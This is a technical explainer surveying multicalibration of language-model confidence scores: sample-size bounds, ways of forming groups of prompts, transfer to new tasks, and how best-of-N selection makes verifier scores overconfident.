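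This is surprising because a single multiaccurate predictor can do no better than guessing. Suppose each input is a row of independent coin flips, the outcome is the last flip, and the class contains only rules that ignore the order of the flips. A predictor that outputs the first flip is perfectly multiaccurate because every rule in the class is equally correlated with the first flip and the last, but the first flip gives no information about the last. If the number of flips is odd, the rule in the class that predicts the majority value does slightly better than guessing, and an agnostic learner would have to match it.

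Casacuberta and colleagues get around this by calling the multiaccuracy procedure repeatedly. Each new predictor must be multiaccurate separately at each level of a running average of the earlier ones. This condition, listed in the table as "conditional multiaccuracy", forces the procedure to return varied predictors. Averaging them keeps what they share and cancels the noise.

The same idea gives the last row. For multicalibration, the result is a randomized predictor, which picks one of the running averages at random for each input and reports its value. The figures 1/ε⁶ and 1/ε³ count calls to different procedures, so comparing them directly would be misleading. The older method would need about 1/ε⁸ calls to conditional multiaccuracy, compared with 1/ε³ for the newer one. At ε = 0.1, that is 100 million calls compared with 1,000, ignoring constant factors. Each call to conditional multiaccuracy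 is itself made up of many ordinary multiaccuracy calls.

In practice, developers use a fast search, such as ridge regression or shallow decision trees, and stop when it finds nothing more to correct. But the limit ε/γ on a selector's calibration error assumes that ε covers the worst group in the class, and a fast search can miss a badly calibrated group. A hostile selector with their own labelled answers and a better search method may find such a group and send only inputs from it.

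### Groups for prompts

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) were the first to apply multicalibration to language models' answers, in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. Much of their work went into making groups, because a prompt is just text and doesn't come with attributes like the age, sex and diagnosis in a hospital record. A group can be based on anything a program can determine about a prompt and its answer at the time of use, and they tried two sources of groups.

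One method sorted the prompts into clusters based on their embeddings and the model's initial confidence. An embedding is a list of numbers that a text encoder produces from a prompt, and prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. The embeddings were compressed to 20 dimensions before clustering.

The other way to form groups was to have a language model annotate the prompts. The paper proposes yes-or-no questions, such as whether a prompt is ambiguous, concerns mathematics or requires at least high-school knowledge, with each question defining a group. In the paper's experiments, the annotating model was given a list of categories and asked which ones a prompt fell into. People can understand such groups, but each new prompt requires an extra call to a model, and the groups are only as good as that model's annotations.

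The starting score in the main experiments came from asking the language model whether its own answer was true or false. The score was the probability the model gave to "True" divided by the combined probability it gave to "True" and "False".

The original loop overfits on data like this, because a cell such as "ambiguous prompts at exactly 70%" may contain only a few examples. Detommaso and colleagues made three changes:

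- They replaced cells at one confidence value with larger ones, such as all ambiguous prompts at 70% or below. For exact multicalibration, this makes no difference if the outcome frequency varies smoothly with the score.
- Within a cell, they fitted a two-parameter curve from old scores to new ones instead of shifting all scores by the same amount.
- They stopped the loop when squared error on separate validation data no longer fell, or when the next cell to correct was too small.

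When they tested the first two changes separately, the larger cells accounted for most of the improvement.

### What the corrections gained

The tests covered six question-answering datasets and four language models with up to 13 billion parameters, all of them far behind current systems. In the table below, "plain scaling" fits one two-parameter curve to all the scores and uses no groups. It is close to *Platt scaling*, a standard calibration method. The figures are squared errors with groups from clustering, averaged over the four models:

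| Dataset | Raw score | Plain scaling | Multiaccuracy | Original loop | Modified loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.324 | 0.246 | 0.243 | 0.259 | 0.242 |
| MMLU | 0.305 | 0.228 | 0.224 | 0.252 | 0.225 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.261 | 0.236 | 0.235 | 0.252 | 0.236 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.476 | 0.204 | 0.205 | 0.305 | 0.202 |
| MathQA | 0.377 | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.173 |
| TriviaQA | 0.280 | 0.201 | 0.198 | 0.208 | 0.197 |

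Plain scaling alone gave nearly all of the improvement over the raw score. The original loop did worse than plain scaling on every dataset, and the modified loop beat plain scaling by 0.004 at most. Corrections also can't add information that the starting score and the groups lack. On MathQA, plain scaling, multiaccuracy and the modified loop all classified answers as right or wrong with the same 77.8% accuracy, which suggests that they rated every answer as probably wrong.

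Overall squared error is the wrong place to look for protection against selection, though. Detommaso and colleagues also measured calibration separately on each of 16 topics in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. These are the errors that a user who sends only one topic would face. Converted from squared errors to typical gaps in percentage points, some of the results are:

| Topic | Raw score | Plain scaling | Modified loop |
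|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 36 | 10 | 9 |
| Computer science | 29 | 19 | 16 |
| Security | 39 | 19 | 15 |
| Religion | 30 | 26 | 25 |

The modified loop had a smaller error than plain scaling on all 16 topics, but the difference was often slight. Histogram binning, which also doesn't use groups, had a typical gap of 18 points on religion. The remaining gap of 15 points on security is large for someone deciding whether to trust an answer. The groups in this experiment came from a language model's annotations, so they matched the topics only approximately.

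Detommaso and colleagues warn that their guarantee covers prompts distributed like the calibration data but not "adversarially generated prompts". The basic inequality still covers an adversary who only picks among the existing kinds of prompt, provided the rule for picking them is in the class.

### Better groups, larger systems

Later work has looked for groups that better predict when a model is wrong. In *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025) grouped programming problems by complexity, code length and programming language. They compared four multicalibration methods and reported skill score gains of 1.03 over raw token likelihoods and 0.37 over ordinary calibration. A skill score usually gives 0 to a predictor that always reports the average accuracy and 1 to a perfect one, so the gain over ordinary calibration is much larger than any in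 the earlier question-answering results.

Fedorova and colleagues built their groups from the model's written reasoning. An annotating model answers questions about each reasoning trace, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, revises an earlier claim or checks a step independently. On answers from Qwen3-8B to four benchmarks, adding these groups to topic groups lowered squared error by 4.5% to 15.0%, while calibration across topics stayed about the same. Fedorova and colleagues also prove that extra groups can lower squared error only if they add information about the score's mistakes that the existing groups lack, which may explain why clusters of similar prompts helped so little in 2024.

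When Fedorova and colleagues corrected the score using reasoning groups alone, it was substantially better calibrated across topics than under ordinary calibration, both on average and for the worst topic, even though the corrections never used topic labels. A class that contains no topics would therefore still give some protection to a user who selects by topic. This fits the guarantee for rules that the class can only approximate, though the experiment doesn't establish that the guarantee explains the improvement. As Fedorova and colleagues suggest, the score's errors may simply depend more on how the model reasoned than on the question's topic.

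Groups based on reasoning carry a risk that prompt-based groups don't, because the model writes the text that determines its group. Fedorova and colleagues never use the calibrated scores as a training signal, so their procedure doesn't reward the model for writing reasoning that raises its score. Training on the scores would remove that safeguard. The reasoning doesn't have to faithfully describe how the model reached its answer, as long as its features stay correlated with whether the answer is right.

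The largest known deployment is at Meta. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a method based on gradient boosting that finds the groups automatically from a list of features. Meta has used it on hundreds of machine-learning models, which together make more than a million predictions per second. In live comparisons on 27 models, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24. Multicalibrated scores are evidently practical to compute at scale, at least with a fast approximate search.

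*When is multicalibration postprocessing necessary* (2024) examined whether the correction loop is worth running at all. According to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), it found that on some benchmarks, ordinary calibration gave better multicalibration than holding back part of the data for the loop. One of the ordinary methods was *isotonic regression*, which fits a rising step function from old scores to observed frequencies. The comparison accounts for the loss of training data, since examples held back for corrections can't be used to train the predictor. The 2026 paper also describes the loop's need to keep rounding scores to a fixed set of values as a practical obstacle.

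Ordinary calibration can also fail when users differ. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* examined more than 24 million interactions with coding assistants and used developers' acceptance of a suggestion as the outcome. Fitting one Platt curve to all users did not consistently make the confidence score more useful. Calibrating separately for each user could help, but only for users with enough data. Each user is in effect a group, and those with little data pose the same problem as small cells.

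### The same scores on new tasks

Most experiments so far test a score on the kind of data used to fit it. Even there, ordinary confidence is often poorly calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of commercial models across varied tasks, found that the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. Two other papers from 2026 test improved scores when the tasks change, but neither uses multicalibration.

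In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) calibrate a confidence score without knowing which answers are correct. They have a model answer each calibration question twice and record whether the two answers agree. They then use isotonic regression to map the first answer's score to how often the two answers agree, which tends to track accuracy. After calibration, the model answers each question only once. The score can be the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer, or one learned from the model's internal state.

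They tested nine small reasoning models, first on the datasets used for calibration and then on other datasets of the same general type. The figures are expected calibration errors:

| Score | Math, same dataset | Math, new dataset | Question answering, same dataset | Question answering, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Recalibrated token probability | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
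| Learned score, recalibrated | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 sampled answers | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

The first and last rows hardly change because nobody fitted those scores to any dataset. The increases in the two middle rows come from the fitted corrections, which matched one dataset and not the other. When the calibration was moved from one set of math problems to another, the error of the recalibrated token probabilities went from less than half that of the raw ones to well above that of the raw ones, so it would have been better not to recalibrate. In question answering, recalibration still helped after the move, but much less. Shifts between groups of languages did less damage. The learned score had an error of 0.076, compared with 0.135 for raw token probabilities.

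Instead of correcting scores afterwards, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, train the model to state better ones. The model gives one confidence before it starts reasoning and another after it has answered. Training rewards the first for matching the model's success rate over several attempts at the question, and the second for matching whether this particular answer is correct. They trained on mathematics problems with numerical answers and then tested the second confidence on other subjects. GPQA consists of difficult science questions, while TriviaQA and SimpleQA test factual knowledge. The figures are again expected calibration errors:

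| Model and training | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| 30B, CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |
| 30B, rewarded for correct answers only | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |

The larger model was almost as well calibrated on GPQA as on its home task, mathematics, so a new subject doesn't always make a confidence score unreliable. On SimpleQA, though, it got only 5% of the answers right, and its calibration error was 0.399, so its average confidence must have been between 35% and 45%. Calibration error in mathematics didn't predict this, since the larger model was better calibrated than the smaller one in mathematics but worse calibrated on SimpleQA.

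Finlay and colleagues also trained a 30B model to state its confidence only before reasoning. In mathematics, its calibration error was 0.023, almost the same as CALIBER's. But its scores barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one only 51% of the time, compared with 80% for CALIBER. The model had apparently learned to report roughly its average accuracy on every problem, like the flat 80% in the law firm's case. On SimpleQA, its calibration error was 0.756.

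Nobody seems to have published a test that fits a multicalibrated language-model score on some tasks and measures it on others. Detommaso and colleagues split each dataset at random, so their test questions had the same mix as their calibration questions. The closest evidence is that they and Fedorova and colleagues report calibration across topics, which covers selectors who pick among familiar topics. Kim and colleagues tested real population changes, but on health surveys.

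The theory gives no guarantee for a score fitted only on mathematics and then used on trivia. The results of Zollo and colleagues suggest that such a score could even be worse than an uncorrected one. In their results, a single fitted curve made token probabilities less reliable on new math problems, and a multicalibrated score may apply hundreds of fitted corrections.

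## How many labelled examples the guarantee takes

How small a developer can make ε depends mostly on n, the number of labelled examples. Someone has to decide whether each answer is correct, which for legal questions may mean paying a lawyer. In the batch setting, the developer has one fixed sample of independent examples from the source distribution and must use it to produce a score whose multicalibration error over the whole distribution is at most ε. The counts below leave out constant factors and, except where noted, logarithms, so they show how fast the need for data grows but are too rough for planning a labelling budget.

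### From one average to many groups

Plain calibration takes few labelled examples because a constant predictor can achieve it by always predicting the average outcome. The average of n outcomes typically differs from the true average by about 1/√n, so reducing the error to ε takes about 1/ε² examples, or 400 when ε is 0.05.

A short, fixed list of groups requires more examples, but halving ε still quadruples the number needed. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* observes that a list of |G| yes-or-no groups divides the inputs into at most 2^|G| cells, and the developer can report the average outcome in each cell. Three groups, such as legal, long and badly spelled, give eight cells and need about 8/ε² examples. Longer lists are a problem because ten groups can produce 1,024 cells, and thirty can produce more than a billion.

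The main result of that April 2026 paper covers lists of groups that grow as ε shrinks. If the number of groups may grow as any fixed power of 1/ε, however small, then about 1/ε³ examples are necessary and sufficient. For ε = 0.05, that is about 8,000 examples, and halving ε multiplies the number by eight.

The extra factor of 1/ε comes from the number of confidence values. Rounding a score to K values by itself introduces an error of about 1/K, so an error of ε requires about 1/ε values, here 20. The developer must then know the outcome frequency at each value to within ε, which takes 400 examples per value. The proof that 1/ε³ examples suffice balances the same two sources of error, about 1/K from rounding and about √(K/n) from sampling n examples.

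The number of examples needed still depends on the number of groups only through its logarithm. Noarov and Roth (2026) prove in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* that 1/ε³ + log|G|/ε² examples are enough. For the class of 63 million groups in the last section, the logarithm is about 18, so the second term adds 18 × 400 = 7,200 examples to the 8,000 from the first.

Some researchers measure multicalibration by squared gaps, which lowers the exponent from 3 to 1.5 but not the number of labelled examples needed. A typical gap of 0.05 is a squared gap of 0.0025, and (1/0.0025)^1.5 is 8,000, the same as (1/0.05)^3.

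### Choosing groups after looking at the data

The first upper bound, from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, was far higher than 1/ε³. The number of examples it requires grows as 1/α^5.5 in the tolerated gap α and as 1/γ^1.5 in the share γ of the smallest group. A group with a share below ε can't add more than ε to the multicalibration error, so one can set both α and γ to about ε, which gives a bound of 1/ε⁷. Much of this requirement comes from using the same data to choose the groups and to measure them.

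If a developer writes down N groups before seeing any outcomes, the chance that the sample is misleading about a given group falls exponentially as the sample grows, so covering all N groups takes only a factor of log N more data. This standard argument fails if the developer also uses the sample to help define the groups.

Suppose a score of 50% is exactly right everywhere, and a developer checks it on 1,000 groups with 400 examples each. The observed frequency is typically off by 2.5 points, but in the worst-looking group it is off by about 8. Correcting the score for that group to match would add an 8-point error. If the developer checked only the original groups, a larger sample would solve the problem, because the number of chances to be misled is known to be 1,000. But the correction loop then checks cells whose boundaries depend on that chance error. After fifty corrections, there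 are far more cells that could have come up than there were original groups, and log N no longer describes the risk.

People can cause the same problem without any loop. A developer might read the model's mistakes, notice that many concern tenancy law and add a tenancy group. If the developer then estimates the correction from those same mistakes, the gap will tend to look larger than it is.

Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020) point out in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* that, in the extreme case where the developer may pick any predictor, some predictor has no error on the sample and a very high error on new inputs. One example is a predictor that memorizes every outcome in the sample and reports nonsense elsewhere.

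The safest remedy is to draw a fresh sample for every correction. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues estimate that this needs about 1/(α⁶γ⁶) examples, which is 4 quadrillion if α and γ are both 0.05. Their noisy guess-and-check queries, which use *differential privacy*, reduce this to about 1.3 billion.

Later methods use each example only once, in order. The algorithm scores example t with a rule built from the previous t − 1 examples, and only then reads the outcome. Each example therefore tests a rule that was built without it. After n examples, the algorithm has n rules and returns a predictor that picks one of them at random for each new input.

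According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, Gupta and colleagues first reached an exponent of 4 this way in 2022. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration*, matched it by treating the problem as a game between a predictor and an opponent who looks for violations. Their method for deterministic predictors needs an exponent of about 6. The 2026 paper then reached 3 by converting a newer algorithm for predicting round by round. All of these figures use the same error measure, MC, which the older papers did not:

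| Source | Year | Examples needed | At ε = 0.05 | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | 2017 | 1/ε⁷ | 1.3 billion | Deterministic |
| Haghtalab and colleagues | 2023 | 1/ε⁶ | 64 million | Deterministic |
| Haghtalab and colleagues | 2023 | 1/ε⁴ | 160,000 | Randomized |
| *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* | April 2026 | 1/ε³ | 8,000 | Randomized |
| Noarov and Roth | June 2026 | 1/ε³ | 8,000 | Deterministic |

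Randomness is awkward in a confidence score because the same question can get 60% today and 80% tomorrow. Drawing each input's score once, in advance, and keeping it would prevent this, but Noarov and Roth show that it can make a calibrated predictor miscalibrated. Take two equally likely inputs, one whose outcome is always 0 and one whose outcome is always 1. On the first, the predictor reports 1/3 with probability 2/3, and otherwise reports 2/3. On the second, it swaps these probabilities. Exactly a third of the outcomes are 1 when the score is 1/3, and exactly two thirds are 1 when the score is 2/3, so the ECE is zero. But once each input has a permanent score of 1/3 or 2/3, the ECE is at least 1/6.

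If every input is rare, the fixed coin flips average out and do little harm. If an input is common, the developer can estimate its outcome frequency directly, without a coin flip. Noarov and Roth use confidence intervals for inputs that are too common for the first approach and too rare for the second. An input that appears often in the sample gets a narrow interval, and the predictor may only choose values near it, so there is less randomness left to fix. An input that appears once gets an interval from 0 to 1, so the predictor may choose any value.

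### Why fewer examples won't do

The proof that 1/ε³ examples are necessary uses a simple prediction problem. There are m equally likely inputs in a row, with m close to 1/ε, and the probability of a positive outcome rises in steps along the row. Each even-numbered input either has the same probability as the input before it or is higher by a small amount h, of order 1/m. The learner knows the probabilities of the odd-numbered inputs, and the only thing it doesn't know is which even-numbered inputs are higher. For example, with 16 inputs and a starting probability of 25%, the odd-numbered inputs have probabilities of 25.0%, 26.6%, 28.1% and so on, and each even-numbered input is either equal to the one before it or 0.4 percentage points higher.

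The learner could be perfectly calibrated without finding this out, by giving a whole stretch of neighbouring inputs one shared score equal to their average, like the flat 80% on law and arithmetic. The proof uses groups to detect this shortcut. Because the staircase never goes down, the inputs for which a given score is too high all lie to the left of those for which it is too low. A group containing only the inputs on the left would have overestimates with no underestimates to cancel them.

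Each score has its own dividing point, though. With one group for each point, each group would include the errors at only a few scores, so its total might stay below ε and the problem could go undetected. The proof instead uses about log⁴(1/ε) groups, each made of blocks scattered along the row. Adding and subtracting these groups closely approximates a division at any point, so errors at many different scores accumulate in the same few groups. The average distance between the learner's scores and the true probabilities is therefore at most about log m times the multicalibration error.

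Any two of the possible staircases in the proof differ on at least a sixteenth of the inputs, so scores close enough to the truth fit only one of them. A learner with such scores has in effect worked out which even inputs are higher, which is a number of yes-or-no facts proportional to m. Each labelled example reveals little about these facts, because shifting a probability by h changes the distribution of outcomes by an amount of order h², or 1/m². Learning m facts at a rate of 1/m² per example takes about m³ examples, which is 1/ε³ apart from logarithms. Randomized predictors face the same limit.

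The constants in this proof are loose. With probabilities between 25% and 75%, the learner must recover every step of the proof's smallest staircase, which has 16 inputs, only when ε is about two millionths. The theorem shows how the need for data grows as ε shrinks, but it doesn't show that anyone needs 8,000 examples at an ε of 0.05. It also describes the worst case, whereas two averages are enough in the arithmetic-and-law example.

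### Weaker and stronger guarantees

Users who need only averages over the selected inputs can rely on a weaker guarantee than multicalibration. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, study one that requires scores to be calibrated overall and multiaccurate on every group. The number of examples needed grows as 1/ε^2.5 for randomized predictors and 1/ε^2.67 for deterministic ones, provided the class of groups isn't too large. Randomization therefore reduces the data needed, which it doesn't for multicalibration. The savings disappear once log|G| is around 1/ε, because every version of the guarantee needs on the order of log|G|/ε² examples to cover its groups. At ε = 0.05, the class of 63 million groups is close to that point, with log|G| about 18 and 1/ε equal to 20.

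Other users need more than a probability. Someone budgeting for repairs may want to know both the expected bill and how much bills vary. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, show that it can be impossible to multicalibrate the variance without the expected value. Suppose one kind of repair always costs 1 and another, equally common, always costs 2. Each kind has zero variance, so a correct predictor reports zero for both. But among all repairs with a reported variance of zero, half cost 1 and half cost 2, so their variance is 1/4. If the predictor also reports the expected cost, the two kinds get different predictions and fall into separate groups, and zero is the correct variance for each group.

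For k properties that build on each other like this, with k at least 2, the number of examples grows as 1/ε^(k+2). With 1/ε values for each property, there are 1/ε^k combinations, and each takes about 1/ε² examples. The same reasoning gave an exponent of 3 for a single probability. The proof that this many examples are necessary resembles the staircase proof, but uses a k-dimensional grid of inputs instead of a row.

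| Guarantee | Examples needed | At ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain calibration | 1/ε² | 400 |
| Calibration overall plus multiaccuracy, randomized | 1/ε^2.5 | 1,800 |
| Calibration overall plus multiaccuracy, deterministic | 1/ε^2.67 | 2,900 |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 8,000 |
| Multicalibrated mean and average deviation from it | 1/ε⁴ | 160,000 |
| Multicalibrated mean, variance and skewness | 1/ε⁵ | 3.2 million |

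### What rare selections cost

All these counts are for an error of ε over the whole source distribution. A user who receives only selected inputs may face an error of ε/γ, so a developer who wants to promise that user an error of 0.05 has to aim for an ε of 0.05 × γ. Cubing makes this expensive:

| Fraction of inputs kept (γ) | ε required | Examples to cover every rule in the class | Examples for one group named in advance |
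|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.025 | 64,000 | 800 |
| 20% | 0.01 | 1 million | 2,000 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 64 million | 8,000 |
| 1% | 0.0005 | 8 billion | 40,000 |

The last column is for a developer who knows which group matters and reports a single average for it. That takes 400 labelled examples from the group. If the group makes up 5% of the inputs, the developer needs a sample of 8,000 to get them. If the law firm can provide its own questions, the developer needs to label only 400 in total.

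The 64 million examples are enough, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. The generic route is wasteful because it requires a precision of a quarter of a point over the whole population to get within 5 points on a twentieth of it. The algorithm behind the April 2026 bound does better on its own training sequence. Its total error for a given group and score grows only with the square root of the number of examples that fall there, so small groups get smaller total errors. If that held in full for new inputs, about 160,000 examples, or 1/(γ × 0.05³), would cover every group with a 5% share. That would put 400 examples at each of 20 confidence values inside such a group. The paper doesn't state such a theorem, but the figure suggests that the number needed may be much closer to the last column than to the one before it.

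Haghtalab and colleagues proved a guarantee of this kind for a measure that checks each combination of group and score band separately. Their tolerance shrinks with the square root of the group's share, γ, but the number of examples needed increases by a further factor of 1/ε. For a fixed gap inside the group, the data needed grow as 1/γ² instead of 1/γ³, so going from the full population to a 5% selection multiplies the requirement by 400 rather than 8,000.

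Checking a score takes less data than these bounds require for building one. Shabat and colleagues study how large a sample must be for the calibration error on the sample to be within ε of the true error, for every predictor in a given finite class at once. They consider groups that make up at least a share γ of the population, and score bands that cover at least a share ψ of the group. The required sample size is 1/(ε²γψ), ignoring logarithmic factors, and they prove that this can't be improved. For an ε of 0.05, groups of 5% and bands holding a tenth of each group, that is 80,000 examples, of which 400 fall in the smallest combination of group and band that the guarantee covers. The two errors can match and still both be large, and the class may contain no well-calibrated predictor.

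### Classes too large to list

Counting groups doesn't work when the class is infinite, as it is for "questions longer than r words" with any number r. Learning theorists instead use the *VC dimension*, d, the largest number of inputs that the groups can split in every possible way. For the length rule, d is 1, because no choice of r selects the shorter of two questions without the longer one. For groups cut out by a flat boundary in a 20-dimensional space, such as that of the compressed prompt embeddings Detommaso and colleagues used, d is 21.

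Replacing the logarithm with d changes Noarov and Roth's bound to 1/ε³ + d/ε². For d = 21 and ε = 0.05, this gives 8,000 + 8,400 = 16,400 examples. But their algorithm works through a list of representative groups, one for each meaningfully different way of splitting the data. The list has on the order of (d/ε)^d entries, a number with more than 50 digits in this example.

A practical algorithm has to rely on a search procedure that takes a set of weighted examples and returns the group that fits them best. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, proves that about d/ε³ examples are enough for such an algorithm. In the example that is 168,000, ten times as many as with the full list. The algorithm also needs on the order of d/ε⁶ searches, or 1.3 billion. Earlier search-based algorithms needed an exponent of at least 7.

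Any algorithm that makes only a reasonable number of searches needs the additional data, at least when d is between roughly 1/ε and some fixed power of 1/ε. In Okoroafor's proof, a few revealing groups are hidden among a huge number of random decoys. Any search that an algorithm can set up without already having the answer returns a decoy, because some decoy fits at least as well as the revealing groups. The algorithm then has to learn from labelled examples the information that the revealing groups would have provided. This limit applies to algorithms that can access the class only through searches, so a developer who knows more about the structure of the class may be able to get around it.

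A selector can also use a different group at each confidence level. The law firm might send the model's answers on contracts when the score is 90% and its answers on tax when the score is 60%. *Swap multicalibration* covers such rules by finding the worst group separately at each score and adding up the errors. It takes about d/ε³ examples even with unlimited computing time, so a full list of the groups doesn't save any data here.

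Customers and regulators may want to verify a provider's ε. For a score with m possible values, Okoroafor shows that (d + m)/ε² examples are enough to estimate the multicalibration error to within ε. With 20 values, that is again 16,400. The computation is harder. The straightforward method makes 2^m searches, which is about a million for 20 values and infeasible for 100. Under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient method can closely approximate the error in general, including for some classes that are easy to search. For those classes, producing a multicalibrated score is computationally easier than measuring the error of an existing one.

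Fewer than 4m searches still give a rough estimate, correct to within a factor of √m apart from sampling error. For 20 values, that is fewer than 80 searches and a factor of about 4.5. The swap error takes only 2m searches to estimate and is never smaller than the ordinary error, so a customer who finds a small swap error can conclude that the ordinary error is small too. Checking the swap error takes about md/ε² examples, or 168,000 here, and may reject a score that meets the ordinary standard.

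## Selectors that compare confidence scores: routers, cascades and best-of-N

Most of the selectors discussed so far picked certain kinds of input, such as legal questions, long questions or patients over 75. Routers and cascades often select by confidence score instead. So does *best-of-N*, which samples N candidate answers to one question and returns the one with the highest score. Whether such a selector spoils calibration depends on which model's scores it uses.

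### Reading only the answer's own score

Suppose the law firm files every answer with a score of at least 90% and has a lawyer check the rest. If the model gets 90% of the answers scored at exactly 90% right, that is still true after the firm's selection, because the firm keeps them all. The same holds if the firm keeps each answer with some probability s(v) that depends only on its score v. The calibration error on the answers it keeps is then

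ECE_sel = (1/γ) · Σ over v of s(v)·|E[1{p(x)=v}·(v − y)]|

Each term of ECE_sel is a term of the ordinary ECE times a number no larger than 1. If the ECE is zero, ECE_sel is therefore zero at every threshold, and the developer needs no list of groups. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves a matching result for users. Someone who sees only a calibrated score can do no better than to choose the action that would be best if the score were the true probability.

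Real scores are only roughly calibrated, and a threshold can select the score range where calibration is worst. The calibration error on the selected inputs is at most ECE/γ, where γ is the fraction selected. As with selection by group, this limit grows as the fraction shrinks.

If a cascade keeps the small model's answer whenever that model's score is above a threshold, the scores on those answers stay calibrated. The large model's scores may not stay calibrated, because the small model's score decides which questions reach it.

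### Sixteen tries at one question

Best-of-N also uses the scores of the other candidates, which carry information about the question. Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard. Each candidate answer has a 90% chance of being right on an easy question and a 10% chance on a hard one. A scorer rates 80% of candidates "high" on easy questions and 20% on hard ones, and the rest "low", regardless of whether the candidate is correct.

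If a single candidate gets a high rating, the question is easy with probability 80%, so the candidate is right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. A candidate with a low rating is right with probability 26%. If a developer reports these two probabilities as confidence scores, the scores are perfectly calibrated.

Now the system samples 16 candidates per question and returns one with a high rating, picking at random if there are several. On an easy question, there is almost always one to return. On a hard question, each candidate has an 80% chance of a low rating, but the chance that all 16 get one is only 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%. The system therefore returns a high-rated answer to nearly every question, easy or hard, and only about half of those answers are right:

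| Candidates sampled | Hard questions with at least one high rating | Accuracy of high-rated answers returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 74% |
| 2 | 36% | 68% |
| 4 | 59% | 60% |
| 8 | 83% | 54% |
| 16 | 97% | 51% |

The reported confidence is 74% in every row. On an easy question, about 13 of the 16 candidates have a high rating, so each of those has about a 1 in 13 chance of being returned. On a hard question, only about 3 do, so each has about a 1 in 3 chance. A high-rated answer is therefore nearly four times as likely to be returned if the question is hard. But before selection, high ratings are four times as common on easy questions, so the two effects almost cancel.

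The selection doesn't improve accuracy here, since a random candidate would also be right half the time. This scorer can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Real scorers usually can to some extent, so best-of-N can raise accuracy while making the reported confidence too high.

The developer can also use the rivals' ratings to fix the score. If 10 of the 16 candidates have a high rating, the odds are 256 to 1 that the question is easy, and if only 6 do, the odds are 256 to 1 that it is hard. A score that used the number of high ratings would almost always be close to 90% or 10%.

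### Why this isn't the winner's curse

The fall from 74% to 51% is easy to confuse with the *winner's curse*, in which the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose 16 answers each have a 50% chance of being right, and someone estimates each chance with a typical error of 10 points. Every estimate is correct on average, but the largest of the 16 averages about 68%.

Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated picking a winner from a set of candidates and computing an ordinary 90% confidence interval for its true value. The intervals contained that value less than 1% of the time when the candidates didn't really differ, and 89% of the time when one stood out clearly, because luck then rarely decided the winner. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, propose a correction that widens the interval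 a lot when there are many close competitors and hardly at all when the winner is far ahead.

Unlike these estimates, a calibrated score already allows for lucky ratings, because calibration pulls it toward the overall average. In the example, the score averages 64% on easy questions, where the true chance is 90%, and 36% on hard ones, where the true chance is 10%.

Changing where the rivals come from separates the two problems. Suppose the firm takes one answer to each of 16 unrelated questions and files one with a high rating. That answer is right 74% of the time, as reported, and would be even with 1,000 questions, because the ratings on the other questions give no information about whether this answer is right. Comparing calibrated scores does harm when the rivals' scores carry information about the outcome that the answer's own score lacks.

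In another simulation of the winner's curse, Neufeld and colleagues made one candidate truly the best and widened the 90% intervals to allow for the number of candidates. The intervals then contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate had won. They argue that a guarantee should hold given which candidate was selected, because otherwise it can fail precisely when the selection was a mistake. In best-of-N, a confidence score that is right on average over all candidates has the same weakness.

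### Measurements on real verifiers

In October 2026, Zhuang and colleagues tested this with verifiers, which are models that score other models' answers. Among individual answers that their 9-billion-parameter verifier scored between 80% and 90%, 92% were correct. When they sampled 32 candidates and kept the one with the highest score, accuracy in the same band fell to 78%. The verifier had been slightly underconfident on individual answers, so 78% isn't far below the reported confidence. But anyone who expected 92% after checking individual answers would have been off by 14 points.

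Calibrating the scores on individual answers first didn't solve the problem. With 16 candidates, the winning answers' scores were too high in 111 of 113 combinations of a generating model and a verifier. The gap grew with the number of candidates in all 126 runs.

Zhuang and colleagues prove that accuracy at a given winning score can't rise as N grows, under two conditions. Answers with the same score must be at least as likely to be right on easier questions, and easier questions must tend to get higher scores. Each extra candidate is more likely to beat a given score on an easy question than on a hard one, so as N grows, more of the answers that win with that score come from hard questions. To check the first condition, they used the other candidates' average score to estimate how easy each question was. Among answers scored between 80% and 90%, accuracy was 75.6% when that average was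 low, 93.4% when it was in the middle and 98.3% when it was high.

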